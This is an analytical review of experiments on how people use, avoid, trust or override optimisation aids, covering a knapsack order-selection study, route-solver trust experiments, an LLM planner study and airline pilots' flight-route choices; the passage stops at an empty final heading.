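Participants decided which customer orders a machine should produce. The machine had a capacity of 100 units. Each order used up some of the capacity and brought in revenue if the machine produced it, but cost something if the participant turned it down. The score was the revenue from the orders produced minus the rejection costs of the others, and 2.5 points were worth €1. A negative score paid nothing. Everyone saw the same ten orders:

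| Order | Quantity | Revenue | Rejection cost | Revenue + rejection cost | In the aid's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 7 | 2 | 9 | |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | 2 | 7 | |
| 3 | 24 | 4 | 4 | 8 | yes |
| 4 | 55 | 5 | 4 | 9 | |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 5 | yes |
| 7 | 29 | 6 | 1 | 7 | yes |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | yes |
| 9 | 15 | 3 | 4 | 7 | yes |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | yes |

This is a knapsack problem with a small disguise. Accepting an order brings in its revenue and also avoids its rejection cost, so the order's value is the sum of the two. Rejecting everything costs 28 points, which gives

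score = total value of the accepted orders − 28.

The aid accepts every order except 1, 2 and 4. These seven orders use 24 + 7 + 12 + 29 + 3 + 15 + 3 = 93 units and bring in 4 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 22 points. Turning down the other three loses 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 points. The score is 14, which pays €5.60.

No other list scores as high. Any list that matched it would have to include order 1, 2 or 4, because the aid already accepts every other order. Order 1 needs 40 units beyond the 7 that are free, and dropping orders 6 and 7 frees them with the smallest loss, giving up 12 points to gain 9. Adding order 2 gives up at least 10 points to gain 7, and adding order 4 gives up at least 15 to gain 9. Lists with two of these three orders score even lower. The next-best score is 11, which pays €4.40, so anyone who missed the best list lost at least €1.20.

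This is the easiest kind of knapsack problem by the measure that Murawski and Bossaerts used. The greedy rule finds the best list whether it ranks orders by revenue per unit or by revenue plus rejection cost per unit. But someone who picks orders by total revenue alone takes orders 1, 7 and 3, in that sequence, and fills the machine exactly. That list brings in 17 points and incurs 21 in rejection costs, so the person earns nothing. People who chose without an aid averaged €3.09.

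### Who clicked

The first experiment tested whether people avoid a decision aid to protect their self-image. Someone who has already made a choice may prefer not to see an aid that could show the choice was poor. Momsen and colleagues had two groups make the same decision twice. One group of 203 people could reveal the aid from the start. The other group of 218 people learned that the aid existed only after making the first decision alone. If self-image matters in this way, the second group should have revealed the aid less often.

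They looked more often. The aid was revealed by 148 of the 203 people who had it from the start (73%) and by 185 of the 218 who got it late (85%). A regression that controls for gender puts the odds of looking about twice as high in the late group. By the second decision the groups hardly differed: another regression implies that about 83% of the group with the aid from the start had the aid open by then. (The appendix captions appear to swap the two regressions, since only the one with the large difference reproduces the counts.)

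The results therefore give no sign that people avoided the aid to protect an earlier choice. A first attempt may make people keener on help, but the results do not show this, because the groups learned about the aid in different ways. The late group read a page announcing the aid just before they could use it, followed by an example that pointed it out. The early group read about it along with the rules for orders, capacity and scores. Some people in the early group may have forgotten the aid was there, since none of the four control questions that all participants had to answer correctly before starting concerned it.

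### What looking was worth

People who looked earned much more than people who did not:

| Group and decision | Looked | Did not look |
|---|---|---|
| Aid from the start, first decision | €4.99 | €2.96 |
| Aid from the start, second decision | €5.05 | €2.93 |
| Late aid, first decision | no aid | €3.09 |
| Late aid, second decision | €4.65 | €2.07 |

People chose whether to click, so the €2.03 gap in the first row does not measure the effect of looking at the aid. Those who clicked may have been more careful or more motivated by the money, and might have earned more anyway.

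The late group makes it possible to estimate how much of the gap comes from such differences, because its members did not choose their group and made their first decision without the aid. Their average payout was €3.09, compared with €4.44 for everyone who had the aid from the start, whether or not they looked at it. Offering the aid therefore raised the average payout by about €1.35.

If an unopened aid changed nothing for those who did not look, this effect came entirely from the 73% who did. Dividing €1.35 by 0.73 gives a gain of about €1.85 for each person who looked. By this estimate, they would have earned €3.14 without the aid, only slightly more than the €2.96 earned by those who did not look. Most of the gap in the first decision therefore probably came from seeing the suggestion.

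The same reasoning does not show what the aid would have done for the people who chose not to open it. They might have ignored the suggestion even if they had seen it, or they might have gained more than anyone else. An experiment on a different subject, meat from intensive farming, shows that the second is possible. *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* reports that people who preferred to avoid free evidence responded particularly strongly when they got it, although their response vanished within two weeks.

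### Looking and then departing

Everyone who revealed the aid could see which orders it recommended and the score they would earn by choosing exactly those orders. They still earned an average of 61 cents less than the maximum in the first decision and 95 cents less when the aid came late.

The averages put limits on how many people followed the suggestion. In the group with the aid from the start, anyone who looked and submitted another list earned at most €4.40. To reach an average of €4.99, at least 49% of those who looked must have submitted the best list. Since payouts could not fall below zero, at most 89% can have done so. The 203 people then divide as follows:

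- 55 people (27%) did not look.
- Between 16 and 75 people (8–37%) looked and submitted something worse.
- Between 73 and 132 people (36–65%) looked and submitted the aid's list, although a few may have found it themselves.

These ranges are wide, but they show that some people departed from an optimal suggestion while they could see its score. In the late group, at least 32 of the 185 people who looked did so.

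Small stakes cannot be the whole reason, though they might have been in the experiment by Sühr and colleagues. Following the aid's list earned €2.51 more than people averaged without it, and took only one click to reveal the list and a few more to place the orders.

Some people may have doubted that the suggestion was the best available. The instructions said the aid "aims for a high score", not that it finds the highest, so a careful reader had a reason to search for something better. Searching hurt people only if they then submitted a list that scored below the 14 on display. To notice this, they had to subtract rejection costs from revenue themselves, because the screen showed the two totals for their own list separately.

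The late group could also easily keep their first list, which reappeared on the next screen with a button to continue with it. Anyone who looked at the aid and saw a different list had to take the old one apart to switch. This may explain why members of the late group averaged €4.65 after looking, against €5.05 in the second decision for people who had had the aid from the start. The comparison is only suggestive, because the fraction of people who looked differed between the groups and one group had had more time with the aid.

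The €4.99 payout is 89% of the maximum, and the unaided €3.09 is 55%. These figures look worse than those from other knapsack experiments partly because the scoring starts at −28. Adding the 28 points back, so that each accepted order counts at its full value, gives up to 96% and 85%. People working alone still did rather badly on this easy problem, though less badly than the payouts suggest.

None of this was complacency, because the aid had no faults and people lost nothing by copying it without checking. The experiment therefore can't test whether people rely too much on bad suggestions, only whether they underuse good ones.

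### When a second person's money depends on the choice

The second experiment used the same ten orders, but the participant's choice also affected a second person. This person started with 8 points and lost one for every unit by which the list's total quantity differed from 100. They therefore did best when the total matched the machine's capacity exactly, whatever the list earned the participant.

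There were now two aids. The selfish aid recommended the same seven orders as before, which paid the participant €5.60 but left the second person with €0.40, because the list was 7 units short of capacity. The generous aid recommended orders 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, which added up to exactly 100 units and paid each person €3.20. Once opened, both aids displayed the scores for both people.

Momsen and colleagues varied which aid participants saw at first. One group saw both. Another saw the generous aid and could click to reveal the selfish one, and a third saw the selfish aid and could click to reveal the generous one. The rows for everyone in a group are averages, weighted by how many people revealed the hidden aid and how many did not.

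| What was hidden | Who | People | Participant's payout | Second person's payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | everyone | 152 | €3.25 | €1.04 |
| Selfish aid | looked | 75 | €4.19 | €0.99 |
| | did not look | 44 | €2.31 | €1.94 |
| | everyone | 119 | €3.50 | €1.34 |
| Generous aid | looked | 76 | €3.98 | €1.28 |
| | did not look | 74 | €2.83 | €1.19 |
| | everyone | 150 | €3.41 | €1.24 |

Earlier research on wilful ignorance suggests that hiding the generous aid would cause trouble. Wilful ignorance means deliberately avoiding information that might oblige a person to act differently. In the usual experiment, participants can take more money for themselves and choose whether to find out, for free, if this hurts someone else. *Willful Ignorance*, a meta-analysis of 34 papers, found that a significant number of people avoid the information so that they can make the selfish choice. According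 to Simply Psychology's *Choosing Not to Know May Undermine Altruism*, nearly 40% of participants across such experiments avoided the information, and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points.

Nearly half the participants (74 of 150) left the generous aid closed, but they did not use their ignorance to earn more. In a regression, their own payouts differed from those of the group that saw both aids by 0.045 standard deviations (standard error 0.116). The second person was no worse off. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, describe the willful ignorance effect as robust across many methods and settings but inconsistent in size, for reasons that researchers only partly understand. The effect may be weak in knapsack problems because a person has to solve the problem before they can profit from not knowing.

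### Hiding from temptation

Momsen and colleagues emphasise that the second person received more when the selfish aid was hidden than when both aids were visible, about €1.34 against €1.04. In a regression that controls for gender, the difference is 0.246 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.124, just significant at the 5% level. The control matters because women made up 74% of the group that saw both aids but 61% of the group whose selfish aid was hidden. The extra money came from participants who did not reveal the selfish aid. Those who revealed it left the second person with about as little as participants who saw both aids from the start.

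In *Do People Willfully Ignore Decision Support?*, Momsen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people avoid information that could tempt them to act selfishly, and that participants use the aids to commit themselves to a more generous choice. A person might be content with a list that pays both people €3.20, but find it harder to submit after learning that another list pays €5.60. They can avoid learning this by leaving the selfish aid closed.

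Momsen and colleagues cite two precedents for the idea, Carrillo and Mariotti's *Strategic ignorance as a self-disciplining device* (2000) and Kandul and Ritov's *Close your eyes and be nice* (2017). Figueroa, Mol and colleagues' *Giving as a Self-Control Problem* (2025) found people trying to limit their generosity rather than increase it. In that study, 1,400 participants could watch or avoid a video before deciding how much to give to charity. An emotional video increased giving, but people avoided it more than unemotional ones. Some apparently foresaw that it would make them give more than they wanted to.

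Momsen and colleagues discuss alternatives to the self-commitment interpretation, and the averages in the table give several reasons to take them seriously. Participants may simply have used the list they saw. The second person received €1.94 on average when participants left the selfish aid closed and saw only the generous list, and €1.19 when they left the generous aid closed and saw only the selfish one. That difference could arise even if participants never thought about temptation.

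The second person's payout was also higher than in the group that saw both aids, by about 30 cents when the selfish aid was hidden and 20 cents when the generous one was. Self-commitment predicts the first increase but not the second. Both increases could be due to chance, or a single aid on the screen may have been easier to use than two.

Participants as a whole also did not give up their own money for the second person's gain, since those with the selfish aid hidden earned about 25 cents more themselves than those who saw both aids. The 44 who did not look at the hidden aid did earn less. But if they had all submitted the generous list, they and the second person would each have averaged €3.20, whereas they averaged €2.31 and the second person €1.94. At most 26 of the 44 can have submitted it, since 27 would have pushed the second person's average above €1.94.

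It is even harder to explain by motives why some participants left the generous aid closed. They had the most profitable list on the screen, with its score, but at least half of them did not copy it. They averaged €2.83, less than people in the first experiment who had no aid. Many people who left an aid closed may have paid little attention to either aid, working on their own lists and ignoring the symbols.

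People may have left the selfish aid closed to avoid temptation or because they were not paying attention, and the share who did so fits either account. It was 37% in the second experiment, where the list affected someone else, and 27% in the first, where it did not. A simple comparison of the proportions gives a p-value of about 0.06, and people in the second experiment already had another aid to look at. A better test would open the hidden aid for a random subset of the people who chose to leave it closed. Seeing it should make them more selfish if they were avoiding temptation, but should change little if they were not paying attention.

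### Overriding for someone else's benefit

An override is also harder to score when a second person is involved. Suppose a participant starts from the selfish list, drops orders 6 and 7, and adds order 1. The new list uses 99 units and scores 11, so it pays €4.40 to the participant and €2.80 to the second person. Scored against the selfish aid, the override loses €1.20. But the second person gains €2.40, and the total of €7.20 is higher than the total from either aid's list (€6.00 and €6.40).

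Neither aid proposed this list, because each optimized only one person's score. A participant who cared about both people could reasonably override both suggestions, since her concern for the second person works like private information that the aids lack. A rule that always picked the better of the two suggestions would miss the best compromise.

However, generosity explains only a small part of what participants gave up. Those who saw both aids earned €2.35 less than the selfish list paid, and the second person received €1.04. If 77% of them had submitted the selfish list and 23% the generous one, the second person would have received the same amount and the participants would have averaged €5.05. By this estimate, generosity accounts for about €0.55 of the €2.35, and the remaining €1.80 benefited neither person.

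## Trust in a route solver with visible progress or editable routes

A person who can see a suggestion's score still does not know whether a better solution exists. In two laboratory experiments on trust, Liu, Marriott and colleagues tested two features that might help people judge this: a display of the solver's progress and tools for editing its solution (*Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*, October 2022). The progress display made people trust a bad solver more. Editing, at least with some help from the computer, made them better at telling a good solver from a mediocre one.

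### Routes for electricians

Participants judged plans for a company that sends electricians to customers. Each customer needed a visit of a fixed length within a time window, and each electrician started and finished at a central depot. A plan assigned every customer to an electrician and put each electrician's visits in order. The goal was to minimize the total distance while respecting the time windows. This is a variant of the vehicle routing problem, which extends ordinary routing to several vehicles.

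The screen showed the routes on a map, a timeline for each electrician and the total distance. But a total of 130 km, for example, means little to someone who does not know whether 100 km was possible.

The experiments used simulated solvers. Liu and colleagues ran a real solver on each problem beforehand, for up to 30 minutes, and used the best plan it found as the "good" solver's answer. They then ran it again with a restriction that kept its plans 30% worse, and presented the results as the work of a "poor" solver. The second experiment added a "medium" solver, whose plans were 15% worse than the good one's. If the good solver's plan covered 100 km, the medium solver's would cover 115 km and the poor solver's 130 km.

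Participants rated the quality of each plan from 1 to 7. After seeing all the plans from one solver, they answered seven questions on the same scale: how much they trusted the solver overall, how well it did its job, how well they understood its strategy, how far they could count on it, how consistent it was, how satisfied they were with it and how much faith they had in its future performance.

### Watching the distance fall

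The first experiment had 28 participants. Half were experts, meaning they had some knowledge of optimisation or vehicle routing. Everyone rated the good and the poor solver, each with and without the progress display. In each condition they judged two small plans (8 customers and 3 electricians) and two larger ones (15 customers and 4 electricians). The progress display was an animation of the plans the solver had found on the way to its final one, with a line chart of their total distances.

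Without the display, people recognised that the good solver was better. The display sharply raised their trust in the poor solver (z = 3.69, p = 0.0002) but hardly changed their trust in the good one (z = 0.15, p = 0.89). The z value is the difference divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 rarely arise by chance. The display also raised their ratings of the poor solver's plans (z = 3.96), although the plans were no better. The good solver's ratings may already have been too high to rise much further.

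Without the display, 5 of the 28 participants trusted the poor solver more than the good one. When both solvers had the display, 13 did, including 6 experts, but only 6 of the 28 rated the poor solver's plans at least as highly as the good solver's. At least seven people therefore trusted the poor solver more while rating its plans lower. For them, the display seems to have raised trust in the solver without making its plans look better.

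Most participants (21 of 28) called the line chart useful. One described the falling line as "a sign that the optimisation is going in the right direction". But the solver output a new plan only when it beat its previous best, so the line could never rise, however bad the solver was.

Nor does the chart contain the number that matters. If d is the distance of the final plan and d* the shortest possible distance, the plan's relative gap is

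(d − d*) ÷ d*.

The chart shows d and the distances that came before it, but not d*. Suppose the shortest possible distance, d*, is 100 km. One solver starts with a plan of 150 km and ends at 100 km. Another starts at 180 km and ends at 130 km. Both lines fall by 50 km, but the first solver's final plan has no gap and the second's has a gap of 30%. A steep fall doesn't indicate a good plan either, because a solver that starts with a very bad plan has more room to improve.

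Liu and colleagues had made the charts look even more alike than they would in ordinary software. People in pilot tests were quick to judge a solver by the slope of its line, so the researchers rescaled the vertical axis for each problem to give every line a similar slope. This removed a misleading cue, but it also limits what the experiment shows about real progress charts, because charts with a fixed scale might mislead people more or less than these did.

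A chart would be more useful if it also showed a lower bound, a distance that no valid plan can beat. Many solvers can calculate one. With a lower bound of 95 km, a plan of 100 km is at most about 5% longer than the best plan, but a plan of 130 km could be up to 37% longer. Liu and colleagues did not test such a display.

Complacency does not explain the misplaced trust, because people examined what was on the screen. They spent nearly 100 seconds on each plan on average. An eye tracker recorded 24 of them, and 18 of those looked at the chart for more than 4 seconds per problem. But nothing on the screen showed how far the plan was from the best one.

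The display also made people feel that they understood both solvers better (z = 3.61). This is weak evidence of actual understanding. People also said they understood the good solver better than the poor one, although the same program had produced both sets of plans. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because the good plans looked cleaner, with fewer overlapping routes.

### Trying to beat the solver's plan

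In the second experiment, 30 people judged plans from the good, medium and poor solvers, six from each, with up to five minutes per plan. They worked in three groups of ten, each with five experts:

- One group could only look at the plans.
- Another could edit them by hand, dragging a customer to a different place in the order or to a different electrician. The new total distance appeared at once, and plans that broke a time window showed up in red.
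- The third group could do the same and also had a re-solve button, which found the shortest valid order for one electrician's visits. The button turned grey when no reordering would shorten that electrician's route.

The table compares overall trust in the three solvers within each group.

| Difference in trust | No editing | Manual editing | Editing with re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good above medium | z = 0.90 (p = 0.64) | z = 2.73 (p = 0.018) | z = 6.35 (p < 0.001) |
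| Medium above poor | z = 3.25 (p = 0.003) | z = 4.20 (p < 0.001) | z = 3.53 (p = 0.001) |
| Good above poor | z = 4.15 (p < 0.001) | z = 6.92 (p < 0.001) | z = 9.88 (p < 0.001) |

All three groups trusted the poor solver least. People can apparently see that a plan 30% longer than necessary is bad without interacting with it. But the group that could only look at the plans did not reliably distinguish the good solver from the medium one, and 5 of its 10 members trusted the medium solver more, compared with none in the re-solving group.

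Liu and colleagues plot the average ratings without listing them, but the differences can be estimated from their statistics. Each average comes from ten whole-number ratings, so it must be a multiple of 0.1, and within each column the z values are proportional to the differences in points. The most plausible fit puts the good solver above the medium one by 0.5 points without editing, 1.3 with manual editing and 2.7 with re-solving. The same fit puts the medium solver above the poor one by 1.8, 2.0 and 1.5 points in those three conditions.

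By this estimate, re-solving widened the gap in trust between the good and medium solvers by 2.2 points (standard error about 0.7), which would rarely happen by chance. Manual editing widened it by only 0.8 points, with a similar standard error, so its benefit is uncertain. The paper's direct comparisons between groups were consistent with this. People with the re-solve button trusted the good solver more than people who could only look (p = 0.040) and the medium solver less (p = 0.048). Manual editing made no significant difference to trust in any of the three solvers.

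Editing may also have helped partly by holding people's attention. Non-experts spent longer on the plans when they could edit them, while experts took about the same time in every group. Each group had only five experts and five non-experts, too few to separate the effect of the extra time from that of the edits.

### How much a failed attempt reveals

Participants mostly explained their trust by their own attempts to improve a plan, and they trusted the solver more when they couldn't find a shorter route. One said, "Verifying makes you confident. Confidence leads to trust."

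This is sound reasoning, because people fail more often when there is less to find. Liu and colleagues report how many of the six plans participants improved on average, which gives the share that they left unimproved:

| Solver | Manual editing | Editing with re-solving |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 100% | 98% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% |
| Poor | 40% | 17% |

Suppose a person starts out thinking that a solver is equally likely to be good, medium or poor. They work on one of its plans with the re-solve button and find nothing better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the solver is good is now

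0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.50 + 0.17) = 0.59.

The failure raises the probability from 33% to 59% and lowers the probability that the solver is poor from 33% to 10%. With manual editing, the same failure raises the first only to 50% and lowers the second only to 20%. People without the button miss more of the available improvements, so their failures are weaker evidence.

Finding an improvement is much stronger evidence about the solver's quality than failing to find one. Participants in the re-solving group improved only one of the good solver's plans, by 3.8%. Finding a shorter route therefore lowers the probability that the solver is the good one from 33% to about 1%.

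Each failure to improve a plan is further evidence that the solver is good, which helps to explain why people who had worked on six plans could tell the solvers apart. If the attempts were independent, six failures with the re-solve button would make the probability of a good solver about 98%. But they are not really independent, because someone who is bad at improving routes will fail with every solver and should learn little from it. The percentages in the table are averages over people of different skill, and they include plans that people barely tried to improve.

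People who edit a plan also test only plans similar to the one on the screen. The re-solve button could confirm that an electrician was visiting his customers in the best order, but not that the customers were well divided among the electricians. Four customers can be visited in only 24 orders, so the computer can check them all. There are more than a billion ways to divide 15 customers among four electricians, even before considering the order of visits. A plan can pass every test with the button and still be poor, just as a knapsack can be poorly packed even when no one-for-one swap improves it.

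When people improved a plan, they usually found only part of the possible saving. In the re-solving group, they shortened the medium solver's plans by 7.7% and the poor solver's by 10.5% on average. On a problem where the good solver's plan is 100 km long, this would shorten the medium solver's plan from 115 km to about 106 km and the poor solver's from 130 km to about 116 km. A successful edit proves that a better plan exists, but it can save much less distance than the best plan would.

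### Ratings without decisions

Both experiments measured trust but not reliance, because participants were never asked to accept or reject a plan. Liu and colleagues counted the improvements participants found by editing, but did not have them submit a final plan. It is therefore impossible to calculate an override rate or a shortfall, or to know whether people who trusted the poor solver would have used its plans. Liu and colleagues point out that participants lost nothing by trusting a bad solution, and that people with more at stake might behave differently.

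When only distance counts, as in this task, trust should have little influence on the choice between two known plans, because people should use the shorter valid one whether or not they trust the solver. Trust matters more when they decide how long to keep looking for a shorter route. The progress display could lead people to stop too early, and better calibration could save time by showing them which solver's plans are worth working on. It would also matter to a company deciding which solver to buy. The experiments measured none of these effects.

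Better calibration here also means only that people ranked the solvers in the right order and gave them trust ratings that were further apart. There is no correct number of points to deduct for a plan that is 15% too long. The re-solving group may have trusted the medium solver too little, since its plans could still have been better than those the group would have made from scratch.

Calibrated trust does not guarantee good performance either. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, a 2022 conference paper, participants successfully calibrated their trust in a route-planning aid, but their performance still suffered. The paper suggests that the aid's incorrect result may have pulled their own answers towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

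In *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*, Liu, Dwyer and colleagues recommend letting users edit solutions and re-solve parts of them, which fits their second experiment. They also recommend showing feedback on the solving process, partly because it "will increase trust", although the same paper reports that such feedback led to over-trust. Their other reason is that a solver can take hours and people want to know it is still working. A plain progress bar would show that without suggesting that the plans are good. Nobody in the two trust experiments had both the progress display and the editing tools, so it remains unknown whether editing would correct the over-trust that the display creates.

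### Later experiments on explanations and visible search

More recent work also finds that people can become more confident without judging better. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, gave 40 non-experts a visual tool that showed how an algorithm finds a path around obstacles. Participants could add and remove obstacles and watch the path change. The lowest level of detail showed little more than the path, higher levels added the branches the algorithm had explored, and the highest showed the whole search step by step. At each level, participants answered eight questions about how the algorithm worked and rated their confidence.

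People answered more questions correctly when they could see the search. But their confidence rose whether their answers were right or wrong, and it rose more consistently than their accuracy. On a 0-to-1 measure of how consistently results changed across the levels, the values for the two algorithms were 0.63 and 0.59 for confidence, and 0.31 and 0.21 for correct answers. Zou and Borst measured understanding, not trust in a particular path, and someone can understand how an algorithm searches without knowing how good its latest path is.

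Explanations can have a similar effect on trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), participants used a system based on Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new trial. All the explanation formats raised participants' scores on a standard trust questionnaire. With explanations in the form of rules, for example, the average total rose from 56.4 to 59.9. This does not show whether the extra trust was deserved. Testing that requires varying the quality of the system's output, as Liu and colleagues did with their good and poor solvers.

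Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, varied the quality of plans and recorded whether people accepted each one. Their 30 participants judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. One planner was a conventional solver whose plans were always correct. The others used GPT-4o, a large language model, and gave correct plans half the time. After learning whether the plans worked, participants rated their trust in the solver at 6.27 out of 7 and in the basic language-model planner at 3.85. People evidently adjust their trust in a planner when they can find out how good its plans are.

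In another condition, participants could choose a step in the language model's plan and have the model rewrite everything after it. Their average trust was 4.45, higher than for the basic planner, but they judged only 1.38 of 2 plans correctly, compared with 1.52 for the basic planner. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is at most weak evidence that a visible attempt at improvement can raise trust without helping people judge the result. Asking the same model to try again also produces another plan of unknown quality, whereas dragging a customer to a new place in the electrician experiment immediately showed whether the route was shorter.

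In another condition, the language model's plans came with explanations. People judged an average of 1.76 of 2 plans correctly, significantly more than with the basic planner, but their trust in the planner did not change significantly. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations help people evaluate plans. This is hard to accept because the explanations stated whether the plan worked, and participants read them before deciding, whereas participants using the basic planner decided before learning whether the plan was correct. Even with the explanations, people got about 12% of the decisions wrong.

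## Accepting poor suggestions in flight and truck routing

Liu and colleagues asked people how much they trusted a route but never asked them to accept or refuse one. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots make that decision, and on one problem the software proposed a route that they should have refused. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. The software is now outdated, but the experiment recorded in unusual detail how experts came to accept a bad plan.

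### Thirty pilots and three tools

In each problem, an aircraft was in flight with a storm on or near its planned route, and the pilot had to decide what to do. Aircraft mostly follow fixed airways between navigation points, so choosing a route meant choosing a sequence of points. The screen showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and the software calculated the flight time and fuel for any route the pilot entered.

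Ten pilots used each version of the tool:

- With the drawing tool, pilots built routes themselves by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- With the on-request tool, pilots could also set the most turbulence and rain they would accept, and the software then found the shortest route within those limits.
- With the automatic tool, pilots could do all of this, but a proposed route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain was already on the screen when the problem opened.

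All the pilots worked through the same four problems in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made each choice.

| Choice | Drawing | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1: took the software's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Problem 2: took the faster northern side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Problem 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Problem 4: went north, as the software proposed | 5 | 5 | 7 |

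Problem 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. This route passed very close to the forecast position of an intense thunderstorm. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and rain, the software instead proposed a western route, which Layton and colleagues considered much more reasonable.

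Smith, McCoy and colleagues' longer report on the pilot experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is right, but it compares four pilots with one. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Layton and colleagues give no significance test for this comparison, although they do for several others.

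The result is also weak evidence about whether the timing of a suggestion matters. Four pilots took the poor route when it was on the screen from the start, and three took it when they had to ask for a proposal, a difference of one person. The software's routes in problems 1 and 2 had been good, which gave pilots some reason to trust the next one. All the pilots got the problems in the same order, so the experiment can't show how much this mattered.

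Pilots who refused the eastern route did not always choose well. One pilot with the drawing tool went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

### What the proposal did to the search

The clearest evidence that a proposal can narrow the search comes from problem 1, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but four of the ten with the drawing tool laid out routes on both sides of it, while none of the other 20 did.

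Pilots with the drawing tool also tended to stay further from the storm. They had to choose every leg, and at one navigation point they could turn towards the destination, close to the storm, or continue along its northern side. They zoomed in to make the choice, saw how small the gap was and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten chose a route further from the storm. Most pilots with the other tools looked at the software's route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed clear of the weather, and 18 of the 20 took it. The difference in routes between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.004).

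Layton and colleagues had expected proposals to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not realised that the uncertainty mattered in problem 1. They remark that they had overlooked the same thing as the pilots who used the automatic tool.

In problem 3, nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic proposal still laid out routes in more than one direction, compared with five who used the drawing tool and three who used the on-request tool. So at least three of the four who accepted the poor proposal had worked out an alternative in another direction.

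The pilots went wrong when they compared the routes. Several examined their own route more critically than the software's. After noting the software's eastern route, they worked out a western one and checked it for turbulence. They dropped it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. With no other option in mind, they took the eastern route by default, without considering how far the storms on either side of it might move.

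Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects. A person discards an option because it fails on one criterion, instead of weighing all the options on every criterion that matters. It worked badly here because the turbulence did not rule out going west. A pilot with the on-request tool found the same problem on his western route, raised the altitude of the affected leg and kept the route. One pilot who had accepted the eastern proposal said in the debriefing that he would prefer to go west.

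People can make this mistake without an algorithm's suggestion. Only one pilot drew the eastern route himself. He chose each point because the next leg looked safer than the alternatives, much as the greedy rule fills a knapsack item by item. He never compared whole routes, and he too said afterwards that the western one was clearly better.

Layton and colleagues suggest having the software show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot must look at the weather to choose between them. They did not test this, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

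### Where the proposals helped

In problem 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, the software helped pilots avoid an error. The storm looked smaller on its southern side, but aircraft going that way met headwinds, while those going north had a tailwind. Four of the ten pilots with the drawing tool went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get a proposal, 19 went north.

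Drawing every leg made pilots think harder about the forecast, but they also had to find an efficient route among a very large number of possibilities. The loss in problem 2 was a few minutes and some fuel, whereas the proposal in problem 3 endangered the flight, so simply counting good and bad choices would miss the difference in severity.

Problem 4 had no agreed answer. Going north of an isolated storm saved 3 minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north. A third of the pilots preferred the longer southern route because it was safer. Someone who accepted the proposed northern route may have weighed fuel against risk differently, so accepting it is not evidence of over-reliance.

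### When accepting without a check is reasonable

Checking a suggestion takes time, and most checks find nothing. Suppose a suggestion has a fault with probability p, a check would reveal the fault with probability q, finding it would avoid a loss of L, and the check costs c. The check is worth making when

p × q × L > c.

If one suggestion in 50 has a fault and the check catches half of the faults, checking is worthwhile only if the loss avoided by catching a fault is more than 100 times the effort of checking. An office worker planning a parcel round might reasonably skip the check, but a pilot flying near thunderstorms should not.

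In problem 3, checking the suggestion took little effort: the pilots had to zoom in on the gap between the storms and consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The session lasted three hours, about half of it training, which left roughly 20 minutes per problem. A pilot making the same decision in a real cockpit would have less time and other work to do.

A pilot who knew what to look for could also have seen the fault. All ten pilots with the automatic tool looked at the weather radar, and summer thunderstorms in Texas are known to be volatile. The software did not use that knowledge, so it was the kind of private information that justifies an override. But Layton and colleagues found that pilots who saw the software's proposal in problems 1 and 3 reasoned less about the uncertainty of the forecast, or not at all.

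The pilots who took the eastern proposal were therefore complacent about the forecast, but most were not complacent in general, since they had examined the weather and worked out another route. Layton and colleagues call labels such as over-reliance "rather shallow" because a designer who wants to prevent the error needs to know which step in the pilot's reasoning failed.

Counting only bad outcomes also hides how many pilots showed no sign of considering that the forecast might be wrong. In problem 1, this was true of most of the pilots who could get a proposal, but they came to no harm because the route was acceptable. In problem 3, the same omission could have put an aircraft between two severe storms.

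### Dispatchers and later software

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, draws on both the dispatchers and the pilots and concludes that a recommendation shown early can shape how people evaluate a situation and lead them to a poor decision. Software is brittle when it fails in situations its designers did not anticipate, such as a forecast too uncertain to plan around.

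Aerospace America reports that Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions from a newer program, Flyways, in a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The dispatchers were not accepting suggestions automatically, but the rate does not show whether they accepted the good ones and rejected the poor ones.

### Trust in the planner and confidence in oneself

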